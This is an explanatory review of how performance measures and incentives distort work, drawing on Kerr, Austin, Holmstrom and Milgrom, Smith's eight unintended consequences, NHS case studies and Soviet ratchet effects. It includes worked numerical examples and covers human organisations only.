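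Skaggs, Manz and colleagues (2018), in *On the folly of punishing A while hoping for A*, describe a more extreme case, in which an organisation punishes the behaviour it most wants. For example, an adviser might spend an afternoon finding the right job for a difficult client, and then be criticised by her manager for her low interview count. Skaggs and colleagues argue that punishment is more than reward in reverse, because people give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones and the effect of a punishment probably lasts longer. Organisations also seem to write down how they reward people far more often than how they punish them, which leaves much of the punishing to individual managers. Kerr advised managers to begin by finding out which behaviour their organisation currently rewards, but a review of the official pay scheme would not reveal the criticism that the adviser received.

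## How partial supervision shifts effort: Austin's model

Kerr argued that an organisation which rewards A should expect A. His argument leaves open how strong a reward must be before it does harm, and whether a weak one might do some good. Austin tried to answer these questions in a book based on his doctoral thesis. Like an economist, he specified what each party wants and can observe, then worked out what each would do. He used Blau's employment office as a running example.

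### Customer, manager and worker

The model has three parties. A worker divides limited effort among several tasks. A manager pays the worker and decides which tasks to measure. A customer judges what the finished work is worth. In the job centre, these would be the adviser, her manager and the client who needs a job.

The customer cares about both how much effort the worker makes and how she divides it. An adviser who interviews clients all week and never contacts an employer places nobody in a job. In a chapter of Neely's collection *Business performance measurement* (2002), Austin and Pat Larkey call a part of the work critical when the work has no value without some effort on that part. For any total amount of effort, some division serves the customer best, and Austin calls the line through these divisions the best-mix path.

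The manager can supervise in three ways. Under no supervision, the manager measures nothing and pays a flat rate (chapter 7, *Three Ways of Supervising the Agent*). Austin assumes the worker still does some useful work, because she cares about it or identifies with the organisation. Under full supervision, the manager measures every critical task and can reward the right balance, so extra effort follows the best-mix path. Under partial supervision, the manager measures only some critical tasks. The worker then shifts effort towards the tasks that are measured and rewarded, a response Peter Smith calls tunnel vision.

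Under partial supervision, the reward increases the worker's total effort but also draws effort away from the unmeasured task. While the reward is weak, the first effect can be larger, and the customer gains. As the reward strengthens, the worker puts so little effort into the unmeasured task that each further reduction hurts the customer more, and value to the customer starts to fall. In Austin's strict sense, dysfunction begins when that value drops below what the worker would have produced with no supervision. A manager who has pushed the reward past its best strength, but not yet that far, is wasting money without causing dysfunction.

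### A worked example

The functions in this example are invented for illustration and are not Austin's own. An adviser puts effort e1 into interviews and e2 into finding vacancies. The value to clients is e1 × e2, so it is zero if she neglects either task entirely. Her personal cost is

½(e1 − 4)² + ½(e2 − 4)² + 0.8(e1 − 4)(e2 − 4).

Without any reward she chooses 4 units of each, where this cost is lowest, and she dislikes doing either less or more. The last term makes the tasks compete, because extra interviewing makes vacancy work more burdensome.

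Her manager can count only interviewing, and pays her α for each unit of e1 on top of her salary. She chooses the efforts that maximise pay minus cost, which gives two conditions:

(e1 − 4) + 0.8(e2 − 4) = α

(e2 − 4) + 0.8(e1 − 4) = 0

The second condition means that for every unit of interviewing she adds, she drops 0.8 of a unit of vacancy work. Solving the two conditions together gives e1 = 4 + α/0.36 and e2 = 4 − 0.8α/0.36.

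| Reward per unit of interviewing (α) | Interviewing (e1, measured) | Vacancy work (e2, unmeasured) | Value to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.18 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 0.72 | 6 | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Value peaks at a reward of 0.18 and falls back to its unsupervised level at 0.36. Any stronger reward produces dysfunction in the strict sense. At 1.8 the adviser does more than twice as much interviewing as she did unsupervised, and her clients get nothing. The interview figures rise with each row of the table, so a manager who sees only those figures cannot tell whether value has risen or fallen.

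The gain at the peak is just over 1 per cent, while the bonus is 0.18 × 4.5 = 0.81. If pay and value are in the same units, the centre loses money unless it also cuts her salary. Other functions would give a larger gain or none, so the table shows only that the pattern can arise from ordinary, honest choices.

### Holmstrom and Milgrom's result

Austin started from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage. Standard theory treated a job as a single task, and held that employers tie pay to results unless this would put too much risk on the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that fixed wages are common even where good measures of output exist. They suggested that this is often because the employer cannot measure the rest of the job.

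One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best reward for each unit of measured performance is

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)].

B1 and B2 are the value that slightly more effort on each task would add. C11 and C22 are the rates at which the burden of each task grows as the teacher does more of it, and C12 is how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The top of the fraction is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The best reward is lower if the tasks compete (C12 is positive) and higher if teaching one makes it easier to teach the other (C12 is negative). The bottom of the fraction accounts for the older concern about risk.

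In the adviser's case, with no measurement error, the formula reduces to α = B1 − 0.8·B2, which gives about 0.15. This is slightly below 0.18 because the formula also includes the burden on the adviser. At that rate, an extra unit of interviewing adds about 3.7 to the value of the work, so the best reward pays her only about 4 per cent of what the extra unit is worth. If interviewing were her only task, the best reward under the same theory would pay her the full value of the extra unit.

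Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through a more extreme case, in which the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. Any bonus for punctuality would shift all his effort to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if he doesn't mind risk. If the 0.8 in the adviser's cost were 1, she would be in the same position, and any reward, however small, would end her vacancy work.

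The paper describes a related model by George Baker, in which the problem is what the measure credits. Baker's worker knows more than the employer about where effort would be useful on a given day. If the credit for different kinds of effort is out of proportion to the value they create, a strong reward directs effort to the wrong places, so a sensible employer weakens the reward. This distortion can occur even when the measure is perfectly accurate.

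The adviser's figures show such a misalignment getting worse. She is rewarded only for interviewing, but when she divides her effort equally, an extra unit of either task adds 4 to value. At a reward of 0.72, an extra unit of interviewing adds only 2.4, while an extra unit of vacancy work adds 6.

### Why managers keep rewards that do harm

Austin's fifth chapter, *Constructing a Model of Measurement and Dysfunction*, presents his model as going beyond Holmstrom and Milgrom's. In their model, the employer always chooses the best contract and can choose a fixed wage, so no employer would keep a reward that left things worse than no reward. Austin writes in *How Dysfunction Arises and Persists* that economists in this tradition see no gap between what people should do and what they do. But where dysfunction occurs, managers are not doing what the model recommends.

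Austin offers two explanations of dysfunction. The "earnest" one is that managers mistake partial supervision for full supervision. They believe they have covered everything important, so when results disappoint them they standardise the job further and measure again. He finds this harder to believe of managers who repeat the cycle several times. In *The Cynical Explanation of Dysfunction* he considers the possibility that some designers carry on even though they know the system is unlikely to work. This resembles the hypocrisy on Kerr's list and is just as hard for an outsider to detect.

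### What the result depends on

Dysfunction in the strict sense requires a worker who would have done something useful without the reward. If the adviser did nothing unless paid by results, the value of unsupervised work would be zero and no reward could make clients worse off. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a worker may enjoy working up to some limit. This assumption seems reasonable for most advisers and teachers, but less so for dull work.

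Austin also thought that external rewards can erode this internal motivation. The worked example does not depend on that claim, since value falls to zero there while the adviser likes her work as much as ever. The claim is also less secure than the one the example illustrates. In another chapter of Neely's collection, Austin and Jody Hoffer Gittell acknowledge the economist Canice Prendergast's view that conclusive evidence for such crowding out is sparse.

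The tasks must also compete for effort. If the 0.8 were removed from the adviser's cost, a reward of 0.72 would leave her vacancy work at 4 and raise value to 18.88, compared with 14.4 in the original example. This could happen in a real job centre if advisers learned from interviews which vacancies to look for. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018), a reader's summary, states the book's lesson as a rule that incentives are necessarily dysfunctional if any important dimension goes unmeasured. That is too strong, because the harm depends on how far the tasks compete and how strong the reward is.

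Finally, full supervision must be too expensive or impossible, because otherwise the manager could use it. Paying the adviser 0.72 for each unit of both tasks would lead her to do 4.4 of each, worth 19.36. The manager should therefore be willing to pay something to measure vacancy work, but may not be able to buy a usable measure at any price. Austin and Larkey distinguish three obstacles. A manager may be unable to put a number on the quality of an interview, to tell whether the adviser or a colleague was responsible for a placement, or to judge whether three placements was a good result in a town where a factory had just closed. Watching the adviser more closely would not help a manager who lacked the expertise to judge what she was doing.

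Employers can sometimes avoid this by redesigning the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers benefit from giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another. In the job centre, one person would interview and another would look for vacancies, though a hurried interview would still count as much as a careful one. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, likewise concludes that firms narrow jobs to stop workers favouring the well-rewarded tasks, and that they need to do this less when workers hold themselves to moral standards. In Balmaceda's model, firms also have less reason to narrow jobs when the tasks are closer substitutes, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's account would suggest the opposite.

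### Evidence that effort shifts

As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on how makers of electronic components chose between employing their own sales staff and using independent agents. Many firms did both, in different districts. The best predictor of the choice was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales, and firms tended to employ their own staff where it was hard. Whether the work needed special training, which a rival theory of the firm stresses, made no significant difference.

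At the time, fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and will not sacrifice it for this month's sales, whereas a salaried manager with the same short-term incentive might.

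Both patterns fit the theory, but neither shows that anyone shifted effort. Franchisees also invest their own money and pay the restaurant's costs out of their 90 per cent, so the reward for sales is not the only difference between them and salaried managers.

PacifiCare's bonus scheme comes closer to a direct test. Under it, rewarded care improved and some unrewarded care got worse. The experts who had expected the improvement to spread were implicitly assuming that effort on one task would improve the others, and they seem to have been wrong, at least for those practices.

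Austin and Gittell report that researchers have found piece rates to improve performance, but mostly in quite simple jobs. These findings don't contradict the model, because when one count captures nearly everything that matters in a job, measuring it is close to full supervision.

Blau's employment office fits the theory less well. Rothstein's account of it is fairly favourable, but Austin and Larkey give a much bleaker one, in which staff kept adapting and at day's end destroyed the slips for interviews that had led to no referral. If their account is right, it supports Austin's pessimism about measurement but not his mechanism, because destroying slips falsifies the record and workers in his model only choose where to put honest effort.

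### Measuring to inform and measuring to motivate

Austin's model is about measures that carry a reward. He calls these motivational because they are meant to change what people do. Informational measures, by contrast, should not affect behaviour, since they describe the work best when people act as if nobody were measuring it. Organisations use some informational measures to redesign their processes and others to coordinate daily work, as when a print shop tracks its stock of paper.

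The same figure can fall into either category, depending on how managers use it. If they learn that a software project is three weeks late, they can use this to decide who gets a pay rise, to improve the way the firm plans projects, or to send more staff. Austin therefore doubts that the designer of a measure can keep it informational. Later managers may use it differently, and staff who expect this will protect themselves in advance.

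Austin's example from outside the workplace is the grading of fruit and vegetables. The grades were meant to give buyers and farmers a common language so they could trade by telephone without inspecting the produce in person. But some grades fetch higher prices, so farmers have a reason to grow for the grade, whatever the designers intended.

One expert Austin interviewed described a workplace where groups measured their own work, posted the graphs on a wall and used them to improve. Then a very senior executive walked past, circled one group's numbers in red pen, wrote "great work" and signed his name. The graphs came down the next day and nobody put any up again. Austin and Larkey point out that the executive had praised the group. But everyone learned from his note that people with power over their careers were reading the graphs. This is one person's recollection, but it counts a little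 against Austin's pessimism, since the system had apparently worked well until that visit.

### Delegation and trust

Austin's alternative for work that managers cannot fully measure is "delegatory management". The manager spends money and time on making workers want to serve the customer and showing them what the customer needs, and lets them decide how to divide their effort. In the worked example, an adviser whose preferred level rose from 4 to 4.5 on both tasks would produce 20.25 with no reward, more than under the two-task bonus. Delegation also has drawbacks, and in *Comparing Delegatory and Measurement-Based Management* Austin makes the choice between the two methods depend on the organisation, the task and how motivated the employees already are. He accepts that in some settings neither is advisable.

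His evidence for it comes partly from airlines. Austin and Gittell draw on a study of departures at nine sites across four airlines. The airlines usually assigned each late departure to the department that had caused it. Staff argued over the blame, and some avoided helping with flights that looked likely to be late, because the delay was often assigned to the last group working on the aircraft. The airline with the fewest delays, lost bags and complaints had introduced a "team delay" code, which blamed no single department and became the most used code for delays within a station's control. Field managers there were vague about how headquarters judged them, and said they were not afraid of it.

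Austin and Gittell conclude that some deliberate vagueness can improve performance, because it shows staff that managers trust them. They acknowledge that anecdotes cannot prove this. The best-performing airline may have had better managers or happier staff for other reasons, which allowed it to be vague. It also kept measuring performance. Although it stopped tracing each delay to a culprit, it still counted delays and monitored its field managers' results.

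An older criticism of delegation comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who observed in 1949 that units with authority over their own work tend to become committed to goals of their own. Austin and Larkey give an example from a software start-up that was struggling to survive. One of its most talented developers opposed software patents, and while the firm worked towards a client's deadline, he was also writing a program to generate random patent applications. He finished the client's work on time. He was plainly motivated, but his manager could do little to direct his motivation. Austin and Gittell concede a more ordinary risk, that some people will do less when nobody can trace the result to them.

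Managers may be able to combine the two methods. *Organizational control and project performance* reports that researchers often find organisations using several forms of control together. Austin and Larkey discuss Codman and Shurtleff, a division of Johnson & Johnson, which measured intensively but did so within long meetings between managers and staff. Only the person responsible for a target could change it. The arrangement appeared to work, though Austin and Larkey could not fully explain why, and they acknowledged that such systems may look successful only because no one has yet found their faults.

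## Eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data: Smith's list

Austin's worker is honest and only shifts effort between tasks. Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York, considered a wider range of problems, including false records and mistakes by people reading the figures. In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, Smith (1995) described eight unintended consequences that are likely to do harm. He did not object to publication, but he thought most schemes relied on too simple a picture of a public service, as a unit that uses up inputs and produces well-defined outputs, so that the ratio between them shows how well it is run. In practice, many outputs are hard to identify, depend on several organisations and take years to appear.

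### The eight consequences

Tunnel vision means concentrating on what the indicators cover and neglecting what they leave out. Smith noted that a school's work affects truancy and, through truancy, social problems well beyond the classroom. A head teacher whom the public judges by exam results has little reason to spend much time on truancy. Goddard and Smith (2001) give a similar example in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, a briefing on the National Health Service. A target for the share of drugs prescribed in generic form may distract doctors from other changes in prescribing that matter just as much.

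Measure fixation means pursuing success on the indicator instead of the objective behind it. Accident and emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within five minutes. Some hospitals met it by employing a "hello nurse", who merely made contact with each patient before the five minutes were up. Official measures of hospital waiting lists concentrated on the longest waits, and Smith cited evidence that average waits had grown.

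Readers often confuse tunnel vision with measure fixation. Tunnel vision harms something that nobody measured, while measure fixation harms what the indicator was supposed to represent. A hospital that neglects an unmeasured service may need an extra indicator for that service, while one that employs a hello nurse needs a better indicator of prompt treatment. But one case can involve both, since the nurse's wages come out of money for other care. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, classed hello nurses as tunnel vision, but three years later Goddard and Smith used them to illustrate measure fixation. A published summary of *Identifying unintended consequences of quality indicators* (Lester, Hannon and Campbell, 2011), a study of British family doctors, explains measure fixation as too much emphasis on specific aspects of care, which sounds more like Smith's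 tunnel vision.

Suboptimisation is the pursuit of narrow local objectives at the expense of the whole organisation. Managers of local benefit offices, for example, resisted new technology that the government wanted them to adopt, because retraining staff threatened their targets for settling claims quickly. The problem is hard to avoid where results depend on teamwork, whether the scheme rewards individuals or the whole team.

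Myopia means concentrating on short-term results. An influential report by an industrialist had proposed judging the police more by measures such as the share of reported crimes that led to a prosecution. Smith objected that many of the measurable results of policing come from years of earlier work. A chief constable could therefore neglect that work for some time before the figures got worse.

Misrepresentation means deliberately reporting performance inaccurately. Smith distinguished fraud from "creative" reporting, which is possible wherever staff have some discretion over how to record an event.

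Gaming, in Smith's narrow sense, means holding performance down now to keep future targets easy, which other writers call the ratchet effect. His example was school costs. Suppose a school could cut its costs by 5 per cent this year, but its next target will start from this year's level. The head may prefer to cut them by 2 per cent and blame local circumstances for not cutting more. Officials would struggle to prove her wrong, because they seldom have directly comparable evidence from elsewhere.

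The school's accounts are accurate, so the head has misrepresented nothing. Gaming, unlike misrepresentation, changes the work itself and leaves the record accurate. The two also tend to move figures in opposite directions, because people who falsify results usually want them to look better, and the head wants hers to look no better than necessary. Many later writers use "gaming" for almost any trick that improves a figure, so findings about gaming do not always apply to what Smith meant by the term.

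Misinterpretation and ossification can occur even without any attempt at manipulation. Misinterpretation is drawing a wrong inference from the data. An outpatient clinic with many missed appointments may look badly run when its patients' circumstances are the cause. Ossification is paralysis caused by an overly rigid measurement system. If officials judge gynaecology departments by the share of operations they perform as day cases, the departments may be slow to adopt newer techniques for treating the same patients as outpatients.

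### The defects behind the list

Smith traced the eight consequences to defects in how an organisation is controlled. Tunnel vision, suboptimisation, myopia, measure fixation and misrepresentation arise because the measurement scheme does not match the organisation's objectives, or because nobody can measure those objectives well. Misinterpretation and gaming arise because the controller (Smith's term for the person or body using the data to steer the organisation) cannot process the data correctly. Ossification comes from an inability to respond to new circumstances.

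Smith puts gaming beside misinterpretation, although only gaming is deliberate. The reason seems to be that gaming works only when the controller has to base next year's target on this year's result. A controller who could work out what a school was capable of would set the target at that level, and the head teacher would gain nothing by holding back. Smith mostly blamed the limits of what a controller can know, even where the people being measured behave badly, whereas Kerr looked for the rewarder's reasons, some of which were discreditable.

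### Remedies that work against each other

Smith proposed ten remedies and set them out in a table, with a plus where a remedy eases a consequence and a minus where it may make one worse. Four of them help with most of the problems:

- involve staff at all levels in developing and running the scheme
- use the indicators flexibly, and not as the only means of control
- try to quantify every objective, however elusive
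- keep the scheme under constant review

Measuring clients' satisfaction, asking experts to interpret the indicators, and auditing the data matter most when goals are vague and outputs are hard to measure. The other three each address a particular problem. Long-term careers for staff reduce myopia, a small number of indicators reduces misinterpretation, and benchmarks independent of past performance reduce gaming.

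Long careers are a remedy with both a plus and a minus. A manager who expects to leave in two years can ignore damage that will appear in five, so the prospect of staying encourages her to look further ahead. But it also gives her more years to benefit from an easy target, which makes gaming more attractive. Similarly, a short list of indicators is easier for officials to interpret, but it leaves more of the work unmeasured and so encourages tunnel vision. A short list is also hard to reconcile with Smith's advice to quantify every objective.

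Goddard and Smith later added a ninth consequence, complacency, in which an organisation with middling results sees no need to improve. Their remedy was to set targets for year-on-year improvement, which they admitted may encourage gaming. Comparing an organisation with similar ones would avoid that, but officials will draw false conclusions if the organisations are not similar enough. The pluses and minuses show only the direction of each effect, so a manager can use them to anticipate side effects but not to work out whether a remedy is worth adopting.

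Where outputs are hard to measure, Smith also considered giving indicators less weight and relying on staff's shared values, an approach that the organisation theorist William Ouchi called clan control. The NHS had worked partly in this way for many years. The idea is close to Austin's delegatory management, and presumably carries the same risk that staff will pursue their own goals.

### Maternity units and hospital trusts

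It is harder to check whether these consequences occur than whether a published figure has improved. In New York, death rates after heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell notably under a scheme that published them. Goddard and colleagues cite two reasons to doubt that publication reduced deaths. Hospitals may have started recording more risk factors, which lowers the adjusted rate, and similar improvements occurred in Massachusetts, which did not publish such data.

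Smith had looked for side effects in a 1993 case study of maternity services. He examined how publishing a well-established indicator, the perinatal mortality rate, which covers deaths shortly before and after birth, affected maternity managers. He identified seven possible distortions and found compelling evidence that some had occurred. Managers were concentrating on perinatal mortality at the expense of other aspects of performance (tunnel vision). Maternity units were paying less attention than before to long-term outcomes (myopia) and to their effects on other parts of the health service (suboptimisation).

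The evidence of misrepresentation was weaker. The rate excluded deaths in the first 28 weeks of pregnancy, so a doctor could keep a later death out of it by recording it as having happened before 28 weeks. There was some suggestion that the definition had influenced what doctors reported. Smith did not want the NHS to abandon performance audit, but he warned that its effects would depend on managers' incentives and on how officials applied it.

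The 1998 study by Goddard and colleagues, funded by the Department of Health, covered many indicators. Officials in two NHS regions nominated eight general hospital trusts to cover a wide range of performance. The researchers interviewed a chief executive, medical director, nurse manager and junior doctor at each trust, except for one junior doctor who did not attend. They also held ten interviews with the regional offices and the health authorities that bought the trusts' services, making 41 in all.

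The answers about tunnel vision were mainly about waiting times. In one health authority, a senior official spent most of their time chasing the trust about individual patients who were close to breaching the waiting-time limit. One tactic was to shorten the list cheaply by treating everyone waiting for a cataract operation, while leaving people who needed more expensive operations on it. Another was to put patients on a "pending list", where they in effect waited to join the official waiting list. The researchers classified this as tunnel vision too, though keeping patients off the official list looks more like misrepresentation.

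Some staff described misrepresentation such as counting an episode of care twice when a patient moved between consultants in the same hospital, or leaving out clinics where the consultant had been ill. A health authority finance director admitted colluding with the local trust over its efficiency figures. A medical director had proposed inventing the figures on patients' complaints to save the five hours it would have taken to reclassify them for the NHS Executive, rather than to make the trust look better. Others said they could have manipulated their data but thought it dishonest or feared being caught.

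Gaming centred on an index of yearly efficiency gains. One trust had started near the top of the table and saw little room to improve, so it planned to drop down the table and get credit for improving later. Some trusts had found a less wasteful solution, agreeing with their health authority that an exceptional year would not set the standard for the next.

The interviewees were less worried about myopia. Regional officials knew some trusts were performing poorly on finance, but accepted this where a longer-term plan dealt with it. Most junior doctors knew little about the indicators and mainly wanted a good reference for their next job. This was suboptimisation of a sort, but it also meant many of them were in no position to manipulate the data.

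People seldom admit to falsifying figures unless they have done it, so the interviews are good evidence that these practices existed. But the researchers spoke to a few people at eight trusts that officials had picked, so the interviews can't reliably show how common the practices were.

### How the list grew

Mannion and Braithwaite (2012), in *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare*, reviewed the published evidence from the NHS to advise Australia, which was planning national measures. They noted that waiting times fell dramatically after the NHS introduced targets, but they also identified twenty dysfunctional consequences of performance measurement.

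| Heading | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Poor measurement | Measurement fixation, tunnel vision, myopia, ossification, anachronism, quantification privileging |
| Misplaced incentives and sanctions | Complacency, silo-creation, overcompensation, undercompensation, insensitivity, increased inequality |
| Breach of trust | Misrepresentation, gaming, misinterpretation, bullying, erosion of trust, reduced staff morale |
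| Politicisation | Political grandstanding, creating a diversion |

Seven of Smith's eight are here, and silo-creation seems to be a new name for suboptimisation. Some of the additions are useful, such as anachronism, where data arrive too late to help with current problems. But the headings separate the classes less cleanly than Smith's defects do. Misinterpretation comes under breach of trust, although an official can misread a figure in good faith. Bullying and low morale are harms that a scheme does to staff, whereas creating a diversion is a motive for having the scheme, when a government under pressure uses performance measurement as a distraction.

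Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, expanded on Smith's list and identified 48 consequences, some of them good, such as pride in doing well. They reviewed 41 papers, mostly qualitative studies, literature reviews and discussion papers, and analysed interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario. The table shows how many papers they cite for each of Smith's eight consequences and what the Ontario interviewees said.

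| Consequence | Papers cited | Ontario interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | 17 | Common |
| Gaming (in a broader sense than Smith's) | 16 | Many concerns |
| Misrepresentation | 13 | Many concerns |
| Measure fixation | 12 | Common |
| Myopia | 6 | Very few examples |
| Ossification | 6 | Very few examples |
| Suboptimisation | 4 | Very few examples |
| Misinterpretation | 3 | Very few examples |

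These figures count papers, not incidents, so a consequence can rank high because researchers find it interesting or easy to detect. Two of the three papers on misinterpretation are earlier typologies. The figure for gaming gives little support to Smith's version, because Li and Evans define gaming as manipulating behaviour to look like a better performer, for instance by choosing easy patients. *Performance gaming* (2020), a systematic review covering several disciplines, focuses on the causes of gaming, so it does not supply the missing evidence either.

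People in Ontario complained most about problems that were not on Smith's list, chiefly paperwork, but also low morale, conflicting demands from the various bodies overseeing them, and indicators that ignored local differences. Concern about misrepresentation and gaming came particularly from staff of the agency that ran the scheme. One of them described a hospital where more than half the patients were suddenly being seen on the day of referral, apparently because it had changed how it defined the referral date. The interviewer also worked for the agency, which may have made hospital staff less willing to admit to such practices.

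Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, studied the Italian health service, where the state sets goals for the regions, the regions for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, and those organisations for their staff. They confirmed consequences that researchers had reported elsewhere and added measurement overload, misconsideration and exploitation. Mannion co-wrote the study, so it is not a fully independent check on his earlier list.

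## Ratchet, threshold and output-distortion effects: from Soviet planning to Bevan and Hood

Smith's head teacher, who cut her costs by less than she could to keep next year's target easy, did what Soviet factory directors had done. For about sixty years until 1991, Soviet planners set production targets for state enterprises and rewarded or punished managers by the results. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compare that system with the one the British government introduced for English health care in the early 2000s. They call the English version "targets and terror" because managers who missed targets faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

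Bevan and Hood accept that targets can work. They credit the Soviet system with industrialising a backward economy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and they wanted to know whether English targets had brought similar gains and similar gaming. They define gaming as "reactive subversion", which includes letting performance fall where no target applies.

### Three effects and the Soviet evidence

The ratchet effect, which Smith called gaming, arises when controllers base next year's target on this year's performance, so managers hold back. Bevan and Hood's best-known evidence for it comes from *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958), in which Nove wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Managers can also argue for an undemanding target before it is set. The political scientist Oliver James claimed that this had happened with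 several of the Labour government's spending targets after 1998.

The threshold effect comes from attaching rewards to one level of performance. Those below the level are pressed to improve, but those above it can let their work slip without penalty, so results crowd towards the target from both sides. The crowding can also occur within one organisation, as when a school concentrates on pupils near a pass mark. If clinics must see every patient within three months, a clinic that sees 95 of its 100 patients within a week and the other five after four months fails, while one that sees everyone in the eleventh week passes. Smith's list has no counterpart to the threshold effect.

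Soviet evidence for the threshold effect is thin. Bevan and Hood list it among the well-documented problems of Soviet planning, but for the effect itself they cite a 2005 article on performance indicators by the statistician Sheila Bird and colleagues. Nove's remark fits, since a director who always delivers 105 per cent stays just above the target, but it doesn't show which effect was at work. A director might stop at 105 because more would raise next year's plan (the ratchet effect) or because more would earn him little this year (the threshold effect). Only the second explanation could apply to a director about to retire, who has no need to worry about next year's plan but may still see no point in exceeding this year's.

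Output distortion means meeting a target at the expense of important but unmeasured aspects of performance, which is close to Smith's tunnel vision. The Soviet evidence is fuller here. Bevan and Hood report that Nove documented several such distortions, including neglect of quality. Berliner (1959), in *Managerial incentives and decisionmaking*, compared Soviet and American managers for a subcommittee of the US Congress. Bevan and Hood cite his later work for the claim that poor quality persisted from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's. In a 1977 book, Nove gave the example of Soviet sheet steel, which was notoriously heavy and thick. A factory has an incentive to make steel this way when its plan is set in tonnes.

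The better-known story of a factory that met its quota with one giant nail is a joke from the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Nove himself warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the volume of Soviet complaints about quality. The state also favoured heavy and military industry, so consumer goods may have been bad partly because planners chose to neglect them.

The planners' own inspectors did little to stop gaming. According to Nove and Berliner, the bodies that supervised an enterprise also wanted its figures to look good, so they knowingly allowed gaming or even encouraged it. Public criticism of managers in the Soviet press apparently did more to restrain it.

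### A ratchet example

A factory director earns nothing if he misses his target, 10 if he meets it, and a further 0.2 for each unit above it. Next year's target will equal this year's output. This year's target is 100 units, and the factory could make 120. The director knows that an old machine will go out of service in December, after which the factory can make at most 105.

| Output this year | Pay this year | Next year's target | Pay next year | Total |
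|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 11 | 21 |
| 105 | 11 | 105 | 10 | 21 |
| 106 | 11.2 | 106 | 0 | 11.2 |
| 120 | 14 | 120 | 0 | 14 |

If the director produces 120 units, he earns 14 this year and nothing next year. If he produces 105, he earns 11 this year and 10 next year, a total of 21 instead of 14. The country loses 15 units that the factory could have made, while the records show that he beat his plan by 5 per cent in the first year and met it in the second.

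Most of the penalty for producing 120 comes from losing the fixed bonus of 10 next year. Within the range the director can repeat, the premium of 0.2 hardly matters, because each extra unit earns 0.2 now and costs 0.2 next year by raising the target, so 100 and 105 give the same total. A director who wants the money sooner would choose 105, while one leaving in December would choose 120.

### What the formal models add

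Economists have studied this trade-off over many years instead of two. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that weighs higher pay now against more ambitious targets later, under a fixed rule for revising the target. A simple case shows how much such a rule can weaken an incentive. Suppose a manager gains b for each unit above target, loses b for each unit below it, and expects to stay indefinitely. Each year the planner moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap between output and target. An extra unit today raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. At an interest rate r, those future losses are worth bλ/(r + λ) today, so the extra unit is really worth

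b − bλ/(r + λ) = b × r/(r + λ).

If the interest rate is 10 per cent, the manager keeps one sixth of the premium he appears to earn when the planner closes half the gap each year, and one eleventh when the planner closes the whole gap. He keeps the full premium only if the target ignores his past results (λ = 0).

Weitzman took the planner's rule as given. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole instead assumed a planner who knows less than the firm about what the firm can produce. The planner wants to learn each firm's capacity, but a firm that reveals a high capacity this year can expect a harder target next year. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found that in a two-period relationship this leads to much "pooling", in which firms of different ability behave alike at first, so the planner can't tell them apart. The planner could promise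 not to use what it learns, but Laffont and Tirole note that somebody usually keeps the discretion to break such a promise, because contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee.

Litwack (1993), in *Coordination, Incentives, and the Ratchet Effect*, added the costs of coordination, which are high when, for example, one factory's output is another's raw material. When coordination matters more, the centre gains more from knowing what each factory can do, but getting factories to reveal it also costs more. Litwack showed that in his model this cost always rises by more than the gain. He suggested that this might apply to the Soviet economy, in which case its planners were short of honest information partly because they had so much to coordinate.

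### Does the ratchet effect occur outside Soviet planning?

As early as the 1930s, observers of factories in capitalist countries described workers deliberately restricting their output. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* describes a firm that installs new equipment. Neither the firm nor its workers yet know how much a worker should be able to produce with it, so it makes sense for the firm to set the standard after seeing some results. Workers who expect this have less reason to produce good results.

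Bhaskar also discusses the economist Edward Lazear's proposed cure, which is to make the early incentive strong enough to outweigh the later penalty. In the example above, a premium of more than two thirds of a unit of pay would persuade the director to produce 120. It would also raise his pay for doing so from 14 to over 23. Robert Gibbons showed that Lazear's cure requires both sides to commit for the long term, which the planner in the later models cannot do.

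*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which ratchet effects were substantial when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This may help explain why the effect was so prominent under state planning, where a factory answered to one set of planners. A public job centre that answers to one ministry is in a similar position.

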